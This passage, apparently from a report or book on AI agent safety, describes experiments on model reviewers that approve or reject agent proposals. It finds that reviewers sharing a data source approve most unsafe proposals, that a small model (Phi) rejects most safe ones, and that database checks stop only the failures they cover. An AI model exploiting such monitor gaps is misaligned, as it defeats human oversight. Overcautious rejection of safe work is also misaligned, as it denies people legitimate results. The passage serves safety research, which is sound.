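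The sizes of the two effects depend on the design, though. Zheng and colleagues deliberately put many of the faults in the shared source, so a new source was bound to help. When both sources were out of date, the same model with a second source still approved 80.5% of the unsafe proposals. Changing both the model and the source made the system more cautious, but it then completed only 27.5% of the tasks safely, compared with 45.3% when only the source changed. This was largely because Phi rejected 62.8% of the safe proposals even when it read the independent source.

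The advantage of a second source disappeared in a check on questions about financial tables. Phi rejected every answer, and Qwen approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Both models were very small and may have been unable to interpret the better evidence.

None of these experiments involved code review, but the comparison partly applies to it. Two reviewers that read the same incomplete request or misleading comment share a source in this sense, even if they come from different companies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which judges from different families miss the same omitted information about a repository. Running the program adds a new source about what the code does, but not about what the user wanted, unless the expected results come from somewhere other than the shared request.

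Showing the agent the better evidence was not enough either, so a reviewer that could only advise would have let most of the unsafe proposals through. The researchers showed the agent a second set of data for 192 unsafe proposals and let it reconsider once. The proposals remained unsafe in 92.2% of cases when the data came from the same source and in 69.8% when the data was independent.

In a final experiment, the actions changed a real database, which could check the conditions at the moment of the change. When it checked all of them, no unsafe action got through in 216 trials, and adding a model's opinion would not have helped. When it checked only some, it stopped only the failures those conditions covered. Actions whose approval had been withdrawn still got through, because the check did not include approval.
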